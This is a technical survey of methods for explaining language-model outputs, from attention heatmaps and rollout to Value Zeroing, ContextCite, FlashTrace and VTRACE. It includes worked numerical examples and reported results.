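*Dodrio* (2021) describes a tool for finding attention heads that follow grammar or word meaning. It draws each head as a circle, which is bluer if the head follows grammatical links and redder if it gives more weight to words with strong sentiment. To score a head for grammar, the tool takes the token with the largest weight as a prediction of the current word's grammatical head. It calculates the accuracy of these predictions for each type of grammatical link and uses the highest as the score. An attention head that always attends to the next word could therefore score well, because an English adjective usually comes just before its noun.

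In Dodrio, the size of a circle shows a head's importance, which by default is the average of its largest attention weights. This average measures how concentrated the weights are and doesn't show that the head affects the output. In an example from a film review, the Dodrio paper describes a head in which "it" attended strongly to "film", the noun it referred to. The tool had not yet been tested with users.

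### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

A large attention weight can have little effect if the value vector it multiplies is small. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to a comma whose value vector has length 0.2, and a weight of 0.2 to "dull", whose value vector has length 3.0. The comma adds a vector of length 0.14 to the head's output and "dull" adds one of length 0.6, but a display of attention weights would colour the comma most strongly.

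The layer then adds the combined output of its heads to the position's previous hidden state through a residual connection. If the previous state is much larger than that output, even a strong attention pattern changes it very little. Next, a feed-forward network transforms each position separately and can amplify or suppress what the heads added. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that these networks hold most of the parameters in each layer, yet a display of attention doesn't show them.

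The hidden states that later layers draw on already mix information from several words. If a head at layer 8 draws on the position of "film", it may pick up information that originally came from "dull". The reader therefore can't safely treat a weight between two positions as a link between the words at those positions.

Attention weights are also never negative and aren't specific to any output score, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against a prediction. A sentiment classifier has one set of attention weights for a review, and a heatmap of them looks the same whether the user asks about "positive" or "negative".

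### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers began debating whether attention weights explain a model's output before transformers became standard. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights on a variety of language tasks and found that they often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of word importance. They also found weights very different from the trained ones that led to equivalent predictions. If one heatmap highlights "dull" and another highlights "the", and both fit the prediction, a reader has little reason to trust either. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

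Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a test has to consider the whole model. One of their objections, according to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), was that changing the weights without retraining can bias the results. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks:

- Give every word the same weight. If the classifier does just as well, the task doesn't require attention and is a poor test of what attention explains.
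- Train the network several times from different random starting points, to find out how much the weights vary by chance.
- Freeze the weights from a trained network and use them in a simpler diagnostic model, to check whether they carry useful information about the words.
- Train a complete network to make the same predictions with different weights, instead of changing the weights afterwards.

Even when the last procedure produced reliable alternative weights, they did poorly in the diagnostic model. This suggests that the trained weights contain information that the alternatives lack. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded only that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation.

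The two sets of results are compatible. In a recurrent network, the hidden states at "film" and "dull" can both contain information about the whole sentence, so moving attention weight from one to the other may change the prediction very little. This can be true even though the trained attention weights tend to be larger on informative words. The comparison with gradients is weaker evidence because gradient methods often disagree with one another.

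*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants a faithful score for each input token would use attention, when other methods were designed to produce such scores. This is a good reason to prefer methods such as leave-one-out or integrated gradients for heatmaps of contributions, though attention views are still useful for studying what a head does. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) also urges extreme care with attention patterns, but accepts that they can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input.

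### Attention rollout in numbers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace information back to the input words through all the layers. It averages the attention weights of the heads at each layer to get a matrix $A$, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each source. To allow for the residual connection, it mixes this matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which links each position only to itself. It then multiplies the matrices for all $L$ layers:

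$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} A_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$$

Take an invented two-layer classifier with three tokens: a special start token, whose final vector determines the verdict, followed by "not" and "bad". At layer 1, "bad" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens draw only on themselves. After the mixing step, the matrix is

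$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

At layer 2, the start token gives a weight of 0.8 to "bad" and 0.2 to itself. Its mixed row is therefore (0.6, 0, 0.4). Multiplying this row by the matrix for layer 1 gives

$$0.6 \times (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 \times (0, 0.4, 0.6) = (0.6,\; 0.16,\; 0.24)$$

The start token receives nothing from "not" at layer 2, so a display of that layer alone would leave "not" white. Rollout gives "bad" 0.24 and also gives "not" 0.16, because the vector at "bad" already contained information from "not".

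The result depends heavily on the equal split between attention and the residual connection, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls unjustified. If the residual connection carried 90% of the information in this example, "not" would get 0.0064 and "bad" 0.0736, so the share of "not" would fall from two-thirds of that of "bad" to about an eleventh. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and its scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a word counts for or against an output.

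### Weighting attention by vector length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a correction for the value vectors in 2020. If $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output weights have transformed it, the norm-based score is the length of what the token adds:

$$N_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

When there are several heads, the method adds their vectors before measuring the length. This calculation gave 0.14 for the comma and 0.6 for "dull" in the earlier example. Kobayashi and colleagues found that frequent tokens with large attention weights tended to have short transformed vectors, which means that much of the attention on them has little effect.

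Length is a partial measure because two tokens can add long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel, or a vector can point in a direction that the later layers don't use. In 2021, the same group extended the score to the residual connection and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. They concluded that these parts largely cancel the mixing, so BERT mostly preserves each token's vector from one layer to the next. However, the residual connection carries a hidden state that already contains context from the layers below, so counting all of it as the token's own information underestimates how much context the position holds.

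### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of one position on another through a complete layer. To measure how much position $i$ depends on position $j$, the software sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head. It leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the residual connections and the feed-forward network, and compares the new output vector $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ with the original $\tilde{x}_i$:

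$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\; \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Deleting the token itself would also change the queries and keys, so the heads would redistribute their attention. The measurement would mix the loss of the token's information with the effect of a new attention pattern. Value Zeroing avoids this, but like the omission score for recurrent networks, it measures only the size of a change, not whether the change favoured a particular output.

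The researchers tested the method on 2,138 sentences, each with a masked word whose form depends on a known cue. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, and 99% after further training on the task, so it must have used the cue words.

"Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers" first measured how much of each method's score at the masked position fell on the cue. Raw attention did worse than random scores, and weighting attention by vector length helped considerably. Extending this length-weighted score to include the residual connection and layer normalisation made BERT appear not to use the cues at all. Value Zeroing gave the cues more weight than the other context-mixing methods did at every layer.

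Another test used a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the masked position's hidden state whether the cue was singular or plural. A method that correctly identifies where the cue's information enters should give the cue higher scores at layers where the probe is more accurate. The researchers also blanked out words one at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct form fell. To compare each method's scores with these drops, they combined the scores across layers using rollout. The table gives the rank correlations for the further-trained BERT, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

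| Method | Agreement with the probe across layers | Agreement with blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based weighting | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Norm-based, with residual and normalisation | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing did best in both comparisons, but 0.31 is a weak correlation, so its map of a whole network is a poor substitute for removing words and measuring the effect on the output. The agreement with the probe is also based on only 12 layers.

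Gradient methods correlated negatively with the probe (−0.77 to −1.00) because their scores for the cue were highest in the early layers. This is a reason not to use them to locate context mixing at a particular layer, but it doesn't count against them as scores for input words, which are a different measurement. In one example, though, they highlighted "hat", a singular noun that could mislead the model about the verb, while Value Zeroing picked out the true subject, "pictures". Blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99.

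### Impact maps from masked words

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measure how words affect one another without opening the layers. They mask word $i$ and record the vector that BERT produces at that position. They then mask word $j$ as well and measure how far the vector at position $i$ moves:

$$f(x_i, x_j) = \lVert H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i - H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i \rVert$$

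$H(\cdot)_i$ is BERT's vector at position $i$ for the masked text. Masking word $i$ first forces BERT to rely on the context. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a square heatmap called an impact map. A sentence of 20 words needs 210 masked versions, 20 with one mask and 190 with two. Masks disrupt BERT less than they disrupt many classifiers, because BERT learned to fill in masked words during training.

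One of their maps covers a sentence that ends "this will be a little different". A dark stripe shows that "different" strongly affects the words before it, which fits a parse tree where they all depend on "different". The sentence also contains the words "media transitions on". The effects between "media" and "transitions" are much stronger than those between "transitions" and "on", although both pairs are adjacent. In the parse tree, "media" and "transitions" belong to the same phrase.

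To test these patterns, Wu and colleagues built parse trees from the maps without training a parser. On short newspaper sentences, the trees gave 58.6% of words the correct grammatical head, compared with 49.5% for a rule that always chooses the next word. On another set of sentences, the trees scored 41.7% and the rule 35.0%. When BERT had random weights, the same procedure scored 16.9% on the first set and 10.2% on the second, so the patterns come from training. But the modest lead over the simple rule suggests that most of the recovered links are between nearby words.

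Some disagreements with the treebank reflect a different but respectable analysis. For "on Sunday", the maps led to "on" as the head, while the treebank used "Sunday". An impact map could suggest groups for leave-n-out based on the model's behaviour. But it measures effects on predicting a missing word, so the groups would still need testing on the classifier's output.

### How much context BERT uses

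A heatmap may highlight three words even when the model's output depends on most of the sentence. In *Context Analysis for Pre-trained Masked Language Models*, Lai, Lalwani and Zhang (2020) compared how much context BERT and a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) use. They trained both models on the same text to fill in masked words. BERT had about 110 million parameters and the BiLSTM had about 115 million.

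For each target word, the researchers masked context words one at a time, starting with the one whose loss changed the target's probability the least, until the probability had fallen by about 18%. They counted the remaining words as the context the model used. Across nearly 13,000 sentences, BERT used about 75% of the context and the BiLSTM used about 30%. BERT had a 65% chance of using words more than 20 positions away, compared with 10% or less for the BiLSTM.

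The gap between the models grew with sentence length. The BiLSTM used 35% of the context in sentences of fewer than 25 words but only 10% in sentences of more than 50, while BERT used about 75% in both. Both models used more context to predict missing nouns, verbs and adjectives than to predict words such as "the" or "of". For words like "the", they relied more on the words to the right.

Lai and colleagues also masked words from most to least influential until the model did no better than with the whole sentence masked. The masked words, which they called essential, made up about 35% of the context for BERT and 20% for the BiLSTM. These words tended to be close to the target in both the sentence and its parse tree.

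These percentages depend on the stopping point and the order of masking. If two words are redundant, the procedure can mask one with almost no effect on the output and count it as unused. The results are for filling in words, and a sentiment classifier may depend on far fewer words of context. Still, the large difference between two similarly sized models suggests that a display focused on nearby words would omit more of what BERT uses than of what a BiLSTM uses.

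### DeepNLPVis: contributions by layer and contexts by cluster

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, built a tool called DeepNLPVis that applies the same measurement to transformers and recurrent networks. To score a word at layer $\ell$, it adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ at that word's position and measures the average change in the prediction score $s$:

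$$\Delta s = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\frac{\phi\big(h^{(\ell)} + \varepsilon\big) - s}{\sigma_s}\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the layers after $\ell$, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the score. A large change means a large contribution, and the sign of the change shows which of two classes the word supports. At later layers, the measurement includes all the information the position has gathered from the context, but the display still labels the position with the original word.

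The tool draws each word as a line running through the layers, with width showing the size of the contribution and colour showing the class. Lines move closer together when their words start to share context, and curves between them show information passing from one word to another. A negative review from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank says that if "this sappy script was the best the contest received", the rejected ones must have been terrible. In BERT, the phrase beginning "was the best" was positive at layer 6 and turned negative at layer 7, after receiving information from "if".

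Another view groups a word's contexts across the dataset. By layer 11, BERT placed "like" in a positive cluster when it appeared in phrases such as "if you like", and in a negative cluster when it appeared in "feels like" or "looks like". This view shows that BERT separates these uses consistently, which a heatmap of a single review could not show.

In the main case study, an expert investigated why BERT treated "dvd" as negative. The word occurred in 39 negative training samples and 14 positive ones, and in one misclassified review its negative effect had reached the position that determined the classification. The expert removed "dvd" and one other misleading word from the training data, corrected two labels and retrained the model. The retrained model correctly classified eight samples that BERT had previously misclassified.

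He also noticed that words such as "love" and "bad" contributed little in the last layers, so he added a small trainable module there. Test accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92%, about 13 more correct sentences out of 1,821. The extra module might have helped even without the visualisation, so this gain is weak evidence for the tool. The "dvd" case is more convincing because the display led the expert to a specific fault that he could check in the data.

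A second expert compared BERT with an LSTM on the same task. The LSTM treated "deceptively" as strongly positive, and the word appeared in 35 positive training samples and only one negative sample. The LSTM classified the review about the sappy script correctly, but mainly through negative words such as "bad", with little sign of using "if". The expert then trained the LSTM to imitate BERT's outputs, which raised its accuracy from 88.53% to 89.33%.

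In a separate test on news articles, BERT misclassified a business story about Google's share offering. The display traced the error to the word "google", which BERT treated as evidence of a technology story from the first layer to the last.

The five experts who tried the tool needed about 25 minutes to learn it. They warned that the lines would become cluttered in texts with hundreds of words or models with dozens of layers, which limits its use with large language models.

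### InTraVisTo: reading the layers of a large language model

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, describe a tool for models that generate text. It converts the hidden state at every layer and position into the token it most resembles. The result is a grid with one column for each position and one row for each layer, where darker cells show higher probabilities. To decode a hidden state $x$ at layer $l$ out of $L$, the tool scales it to a standard size and multiplies it by a blend of the model's input embeddings and output weights:

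$$W^{(l)} = \Big(1 - \frac{l}{L}\Big) W_{\text{in}}^{\top} + \frac{l}{L}\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Early layers use mostly the input vocabulary and late layers mostly the output vocabulary. The method needs no extra training, but the grid won't show any information in a hidden state that doesn't correspond to a single token.

A second display, a Sankey diagram, draws the flow of information as bands of different widths. The tool starts from the output and works backwards, dividing the flow at each step by the lengths of the vectors. If $\delta$ is what the attention heads add and $x$ is the state that arrives through the residual connection, the heads receive the share

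$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert + \lVert x \rVert}$$

If the attention update has length 2 and the vector already at that position has length 8, the tool assigns 20% of the flow to attention and 80% to the same position. Rollout always assigns half to each. The tool treats feed-forward networks in the same way as attention. It then divides the attention flow among positions by their average attention weight, which ignores differences in their value vectors. It also ignores the direction of an update, so one that erases information gets the same share as an equally long one that adds information.

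Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a 32-layer model, to reverse the number 13843234. It produced 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and a 3. The grid showed an 8 in the feed-forward output near layer 29 at the position of the first wrong digit, but the 3 remained the leading candidate. They attributed the error to the model computing the right digit but failing to carry it to the output. The flow diagram supported this only slightly, since that feed-forward block had 1.7% of the flow and the others at the same layer had at least 1.8%.

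They then used the tool to insert the vector for "8" into the hidden state before the mistake. The model produced 8 and then 3 in the right order, but added an extra 3 at the end. The experiment shows that a change at this point can alter the answer, but not why the model made the mistake, because inserting the right digit could correct the output whatever the cause.

### Attribution graphs

Decoded tokens and flow widths leave out most of what happens inside the feed-forward networks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic address this with attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a substitute for the feed-forward networks, made of features that each respond to a recognisable pattern or concept. Only a few features are active at a time. For a given prompt, the graph links the input tokens to the active features, and the features to one another and to the output token.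 If a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph can show "Dallas" activating features related to Texas, which support "Austin". A heatmap could mark "Dallas" as important but would not show this intermediate step.

The graphs depend on how closely the substitute matches the original model. Where the two differ, the method adds error terms, which carry an effect forward without explaining it. The method also keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so a graph can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the attention heads moved it.

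## Showing contributions to generated text

A model that generates text makes a separate prediction for every token of its answer, whereas a classifier makes one prediction for a whole text. Each token's prediction has its own target score, usually the token's log-probability, and its own contributions from the prompt and the answer tokens already produced. To measure these contributions, a tool keeps the answer fixed and scores the same tokens before and after each change to the text. If the model wrote a new answer after every change, there would be no common target to compare.

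### The source-target matrix

The contributions form a source-target matrix, with a row for each answer token and a column for each token that could have influenced it. Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens and the answer has 100. The first answer token has 300 possible sources, and the last has 399, because the 99 answer tokens before it also count. The total is

$$100 \times 300 + (0 + 1 + \cdots + 99) = 30{,}000 + 4{,}950 = 34{,}950$$

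Leave-one-out fills this matrix column by column. It masks one source, runs the model over the whole text, and measures how the score of every later answer token changes. Each source needs its own run, so the example takes 400 runs. Gradient methods fill the matrix row by row, with one backward pass for each answer token.

A tool can draw the full matrix as a grid of coloured cells. The grid shows large patterns, such as the diagonal stripe that might appear when a model copies a sentence from the prompt. But 34,950 cells are too many to read one by one, and the tokens that label the rows and columns no longer form readable text.

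A tool can instead show one row at a time. In the Interpreto library, the user selects an answer token and the display colours its sources in the running text. Poché and colleagues demonstrate this with a sentence that ends "but, for HF language models, it is even better". When the user selects "models", the strongest source is "language", the word just before it in the output. A display that coloured only the prompt would not have shown this source. The drawback is that the user has to know which tokens to check.

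Inseq is an open-source toolkit for applying attribution methods to models that generate text. Poché and colleagues compare it with their own library and list it as supporting generation but not classification. According to their table, Inseq has no interactive view for selecting output tokens, no measures of faithfulness, and no setting to switch between tokens, words and sentences. Two more general libraries, Captum and SHAP, support both generation and classification.

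### Summing over spans

Readers usually want to know why a model wrote a phrase or a sentence rather than just one token. The log-probability of a span is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a tool can add up the matrix rows for those tokens. It can also add up the columns for the tokens in a prompt sentence to get one score for that sentence.

These sums can hide large effects. Suppose a prompt contains the review "The screen is superb. The battery died within a week", and the model summarises it as "Great screen, poor battery". The table gives invented contributions, measured in log-probability.

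| Source word | "Great" | "screen" | "poor" | "battery" | Sum | Sum without signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 2.5 | 0.3 | −2.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| "died" | −1.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

"Superb" strongly supports "Great" and opposes "poor" almost as strongly, so its contributions nearly cancel when summed. A heatmap of the sums would colour "died" more than twice as strongly as "superb", although "superb" has the larger effect on individual words. The sum of 0.5 correctly measures the effect on the whole answer, which would be about 1.6 times less likely without "superb", but the same sum could come from a word with little effect or from one with large effects in both directions.

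Adding the sizes of the contributions without their signs loses their direction, as also happens when a tool combines the dimensions of an embedding. It is better to show the positive and negative totals separately, here 2.8 and −2.3 for "superb". Similarly, when scoring passages of a model's reasoning, *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* measures the overall strength of a passage's attributions separately from how consistent their direction is.

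Summing contributions is only meaningful if they add up to something measurable. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with this property. The method runs the model twice on the same answer, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text token. It then divides the difference in the answer's log-probability among the tokens.

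To divide it, DeltaTrace works backwards through the network as a gradient method does, but it uses the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at a single point. If a unit's input changes from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and its output from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the slope is

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

For the earlier toy function, where gradient times input gave zero, the slope between inputs of 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives the correct output change of 1. Where the network multiplies two changing values, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. The signed token scores add up to the measured difference, and a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. However, the comparison text is missing all the chosen tokens at once, so the concern about unnatural inputs applies here too.

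### ContextCite: switching sentences off at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the matrix by measuring whole sentences from the start. Their method explains which parts of a supplied context, such as a set of news articles, led a model to make a statement. It works in four steps:

- Split the context into sentences, and remove a random selection of them.
- Run the model on what remains, and record the probability of the original answer.
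- Convert the probability to log-odds, and repeat with other random selections.
- Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.

If $v_i$ is 1 when sentence $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the linear model is

$$\hat{g}(v) = b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's contribution. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also lets the method work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 runs to find the two sentences mainly responsible, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99.

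Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 runs on Llama-3-8B and a smaller model, Phi-3-mini. The tasks were answering questions from a Wikipedia article, combining facts from several documents, and summarising news. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of each statement fell. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and similarity in meaning. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a tool that relies on it may work for one model and fail for another.

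A linear model cannot represent interactions. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" in the earlier film review were in separate sentences, and the four versions had the same logits as before. A linear model fitted to all four versions without the penalty would give the sentences weights of 1.8 and 1.7, the same as their Shapley values, but its prediction for every version would be wrong by 0.75. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that linear models were often accurate in practice. When a context repeats the same fact many times, a user should check how accurate the linear model's predictions are on new random removals.

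ContextCite identifies text that caused a statement, which may not be text that supports it. If a model generates a false claim based on a misinterpreted sentence, ContextCite should highlight that sentence, but a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. Finding causes also helps with security. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

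### Influence that passes through generated reasoning

ContextCite explains one statement in a longer answer while keeping the earlier part of the answer in place. Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "The battery died within a week", and the model writes "The battery is unreliable" and concludes "Don't buy this phone". Removing the battery sentence from the prompt may barely change the probability of the conclusion, because "The battery is unreliable" is still in the answer. The measurement captures the prompt's direct effect on the conclusion but misses its effect through the generated text.

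In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave Qwen3-8B a task that required finding several facts in a long text, and explained its correct answers with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. After excluding the generated tokens from the ranking, they found that the top 10% contained 26% of the important prompt tokens when the model answered directly and less than 10% when it reasoned first.

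Reasoning tokens get high scores because the model does draw on them, but these scores don't show which part of the prompt led to the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) builds a graph that links each generated piece of text to the prompt and to everything generated before it, then follows the paths back. This graph connects pieces of text, unlike Anthropic's attribution graphs, which connect features inside the model. The method improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average.

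#### Information-flow routes

Ferrando and Voita's information-flow routes, a method from 2024, follow influence inside the network. They start at the output and work down through the layers, scoring each attention head, feed-forward network and residual connection by how much it supplied to the vector above it. Pan and colleagues give the score for a part $z$ of a vector $y$ as

$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

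where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $y$ is (3, 1) and one part is (2, 0), removing it leaves (1, 1), so the total falls from 4 to 2 and the part scores 2. A part of (−1, 0) scores zero, because removing it would make the vector larger. Unlike a plain measure of vector length, the score therefore gives no credit to a part that works against the result, but it also hides opposition from the reader.

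These routes can pass through the positions of reasoning tokens, but they end at the embeddings that enter the first layer. When a model generates "unreliable", it feeds that token back in as a new input. A route that ends at this input does not show why the model chose "unreliable", because it does not follow the earlier prediction that produced the token.

#### FlashTrace

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, continues the trace from there. It first attributes the answer to the prompt and the reasoning. The reasoning tokens then become the new target, weighted by the scores they just received, and the method attributes them to whatever came before. Each repetition is called a hop. If $w^{(k)}$ is the attribution that reaches the prompt at hop $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share that stays on the reasoning, the prompt's final scores are

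$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

Suppose the first pass attributes 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the next pass attributes 40% of the reasoning's share to the prompt. The prompt's share rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46%.

Tracing thousands of reasoning tokens one at a time would be slow, so FlashTrace treats them as a single span. In an attention head, source token $j$ adds the vector $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to position $i$. The vector $v_j$ is the same for every position, so the method can add up the attention weights first:

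$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

FlashTrace then computes $v_j$ once per source, however long the span $S$ is. For a span of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while information-flow routes took more than 38 minutes.

The shortcut loses a little accuracy. Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with a full token-by-token trace on questions that require several steps of reasoning, using a deletion test in which lower scores are better. FlashTrace scored 0.128 and took 0.72 seconds, while the full trace scored 0.116 and took 11.2 seconds.

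Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace did much better than information-flow routes, but the size of the gap seems to depend on how they set up the test, and not only on whether the method follows the reasoning. They had both methods find the relevant statements in texts that pass a value from one variable to another. FlashTrace recovered 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens, and information-flow routes recovered 14% to 25%. Liang and colleagues later used the same released examples and the same model, but explained only the final answer, ranked only tokens in the passage, and allowed a larger selection for the longer chains. FlashTrace then averaged 77%, information-flow routes 79% and DeltaTrace 88%.

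DeltaTrace also did best on 10 of 13 tasks in a deletion test that scores the reasoning and the answer together. Its largest improvement over FlashTrace was on mathematics problems (0.232 against 0.349). When the whole response is the target, the prompt's effect on each reasoning step counts directly, so there is less need to trace paths. But the result explains why the model produced the whole response, which is a different question from why it reached its conclusion.

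#### Tracing through a conversation

The same problem arises when an assistant's answer depends on something it said several turns earlier. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each turn back through its own context instead of attributing the last turn directly to the whole conversation. With influence measured by attention weights, this raised the share of correct source turns found on the TauBench dataset from 18% to 87%.

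Part of the improvement may come from finding relevant text, whether or not the model used it. The paper also applied the recursive search to a scorer that compares meanings without looking inside the model, and its result rose from 39.8% to 76.5%. So agreement with labelled sources is weak evidence that a display is faithful to the model.

### Adding up every path

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the limit on the number of hops. Its method, VTRACE, first builds a matrix $W$ of direct links between all pairs of tokens. Each entry measures how closely the vector that one token supplies through attention aligns with the total update at the other, averaged over layers. The method then sets negative entries to zero and divides all entries by the largest one.

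Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, a further multiplication gives all three-step paths, and so on. Since influence only runs forward through a text, the sum has a last term and a simple closed form:

$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = (I - W)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose a prompt word links to a first reasoning token with a strength of 0.8 and to the answer with 0.05. The first reasoning token links to a second with 0.5 and to the answer with 0.2, and the second links to the answer with 0.6. The prompt word's total influence on the answer is

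$$0.05 + (0.8 \times 0.2) + (0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.45$$

The direct link supplies only a ninth of this. A method that allowed one intermediate token would stop at 0.21.

Because the matrix covers the whole sequence, explaining more of the answer takes very little extra time. The median running time was 0.24 seconds for one span and 0.26 seconds for all the generated tokens.

Counting all paths, rather than only direct links, shifted credit to much earlier tokens. With direct links alone, 22% of the credit for a generated token went to the token just before it, and 58% went to the preceding 20 tokens combined. With all paths included, the token just before it got 5%, and tokens more than 20 positions back got 75%.

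Some of this shift arises because distant tokens have more possible paths to the target, and the method adds all of them. In an extreme case where every pair of tokens had a link of 0.1, the token just before the target would score 0.1 and a token 50 positions back would score about 10.7. Real links vary and are often weaker, but credit given to distant text doesn't by itself show that the model relied on it. Walker and Ewetz limit this effect by making the links into each piece of text add up to 1, so a path divides credit instead of creating more.

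Better evidence comes from removing the high-scoring tokens. When Yuan and colleagues switched off the multi-step paths, the deletion score for prompt text and images together worsened from 0.187 to 0.273. Adding similar paths also improved the information-flow routes method. The benefit may be smaller for text alone, because all their tests used models that answer questions about images. Pan and colleagues found that one hop was usually enough for text, while in VTRACE's tests the credit reaching the image was still rising after eight steps.

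VTRACE's final colours show each token's score, which is the influence the token passes on to the answer multiplied by one plus the influence it receives from earlier tokens. A word can therefore score highly because many paths pass through it, even if it introduced little new information. The method also discards negative links, so the colours cannot show that a word counted against the answer.

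### Models behind an interface

Many users can reach a model only through an interface that hides its weights and hidden states, so they can't use DeltaTrace, FlashTrace or VTRACE. They can still use ContextCite, leave-one-out and Shapley estimates if the interface can return the probability of a text they supply. An interface that gives probabilities only for newly generated tokens is less useful, because the model may write a different answer after each change to the context, and the user then can't score the original one.

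Measuring contributions from outside the model works better for some units of text than others. In Liang and colleagues' tests on chains of variables, two methods that altered individual tokens each recovered about 30% of the relevant tokens, less than half as many as information-flow routes. ContextCite came much closer to an internal method in *Tokengeist*. Across four models, it scored 65.1 to 67.0 at finding links between turns, while recursive tracing with attention scored 65.7 to 73.0. When only probabilities are available, a user will probably learn more from removing sentences than from removing individual tokens.

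If the interface returns only text, a single comparison proves little, because the same prompt can produce different answers by chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare groups of answers instead. Their method replaces a prompt token with one of its nearest neighbours in meaning and samples several answers to both versions of the prompt. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, so that two differently worded answers with the same meaning count as similar. The method then computes the energy distance between the two groups:

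$$E = 2A - B - C$$

Here $A$ is the average distance between answers from different groups, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances within each group. If $A$ is 0.30, $B$ is 0.20 and $C$ is 0.22, the energy distance is 0.18. If the replacement had no effect, the three averages would be about equal and the energy distance would be close to zero. The method averages the energy distance over several neighbours and colours the token by that average. It also reports a p-value, which indicates how easily chance could have produced the difference.

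Rauba and colleagues illustrate the display with requests for legal advice. In one prompt, the answers depended most on the alleged crime, as expected. In another, they were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. An auditor could find this without access to the model's internals, then try other names to check whether the pattern holds.

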